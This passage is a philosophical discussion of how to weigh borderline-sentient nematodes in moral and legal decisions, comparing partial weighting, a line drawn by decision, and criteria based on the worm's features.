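One response is to give them partial weight. Suppose a definitely sentient nematode would have one millionth of the weight of a human. If there is a 1% chance that nematodes are sentient, there is a 1% chance that their total weight equals that of 440 trillion humans and a 99% chance that it is zero. If they are borderline and someone gives them 1% of the full weight, their total equals that of 4.4 trillion humans. The expected total is the same in both cases, but the second involves no gamble. Someone who ignores nematodes in the first case because the probability is too low would need a different reason to ignore them in the second.

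If the change from non-sentient to sentient creatures is gradual, partial weight avoids the odd result that one tiny difference takes a creature from no weight to full weight. But a borderline creature doesn't have half a pain, any more than a borderline bald man has half a bald head. And no fact about the worm determines whether the fraction should be 1% or some other number.

Another response is to draw a line by decision, as the law does with adulthood. People mature gradually, but many countries treat them as adults from their eighteenth birthday because courts and schools need a rule. A citizens' panel could draw a similar line for sentience. It would still need to treat similar creatures alike, and it shouldn't draw the line just to exclude animals that are expensive to protect. The decision would settle what people have to do, but not whether nematodes are sentient.

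A third possibility is to ask which of the worm's features matter, without deciding whether the word "sentient" applies to it. A panel might decide that animals deserve some protection if they keep trying to escape harm and can learn to avoid it. Researchers could then investigate which animals do this. But this approach won't satisfy someone who thinks those features matter only if the animal feels something.

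For law, a decision guided by such features seems the best of the three, because officials need a rule they can apply and people can challenge. For someone trying to add up the good and harm an action does, partial weight is reasonable as long as they treat the fraction as a choice, since no experiment on worms could show that 1% or one in a trillion was wrong. With the other guesses unchanged, nematodes outweigh humanity at 1%, while at one in a trillion all the world's soil nematodes together count for about as much as 440 people.
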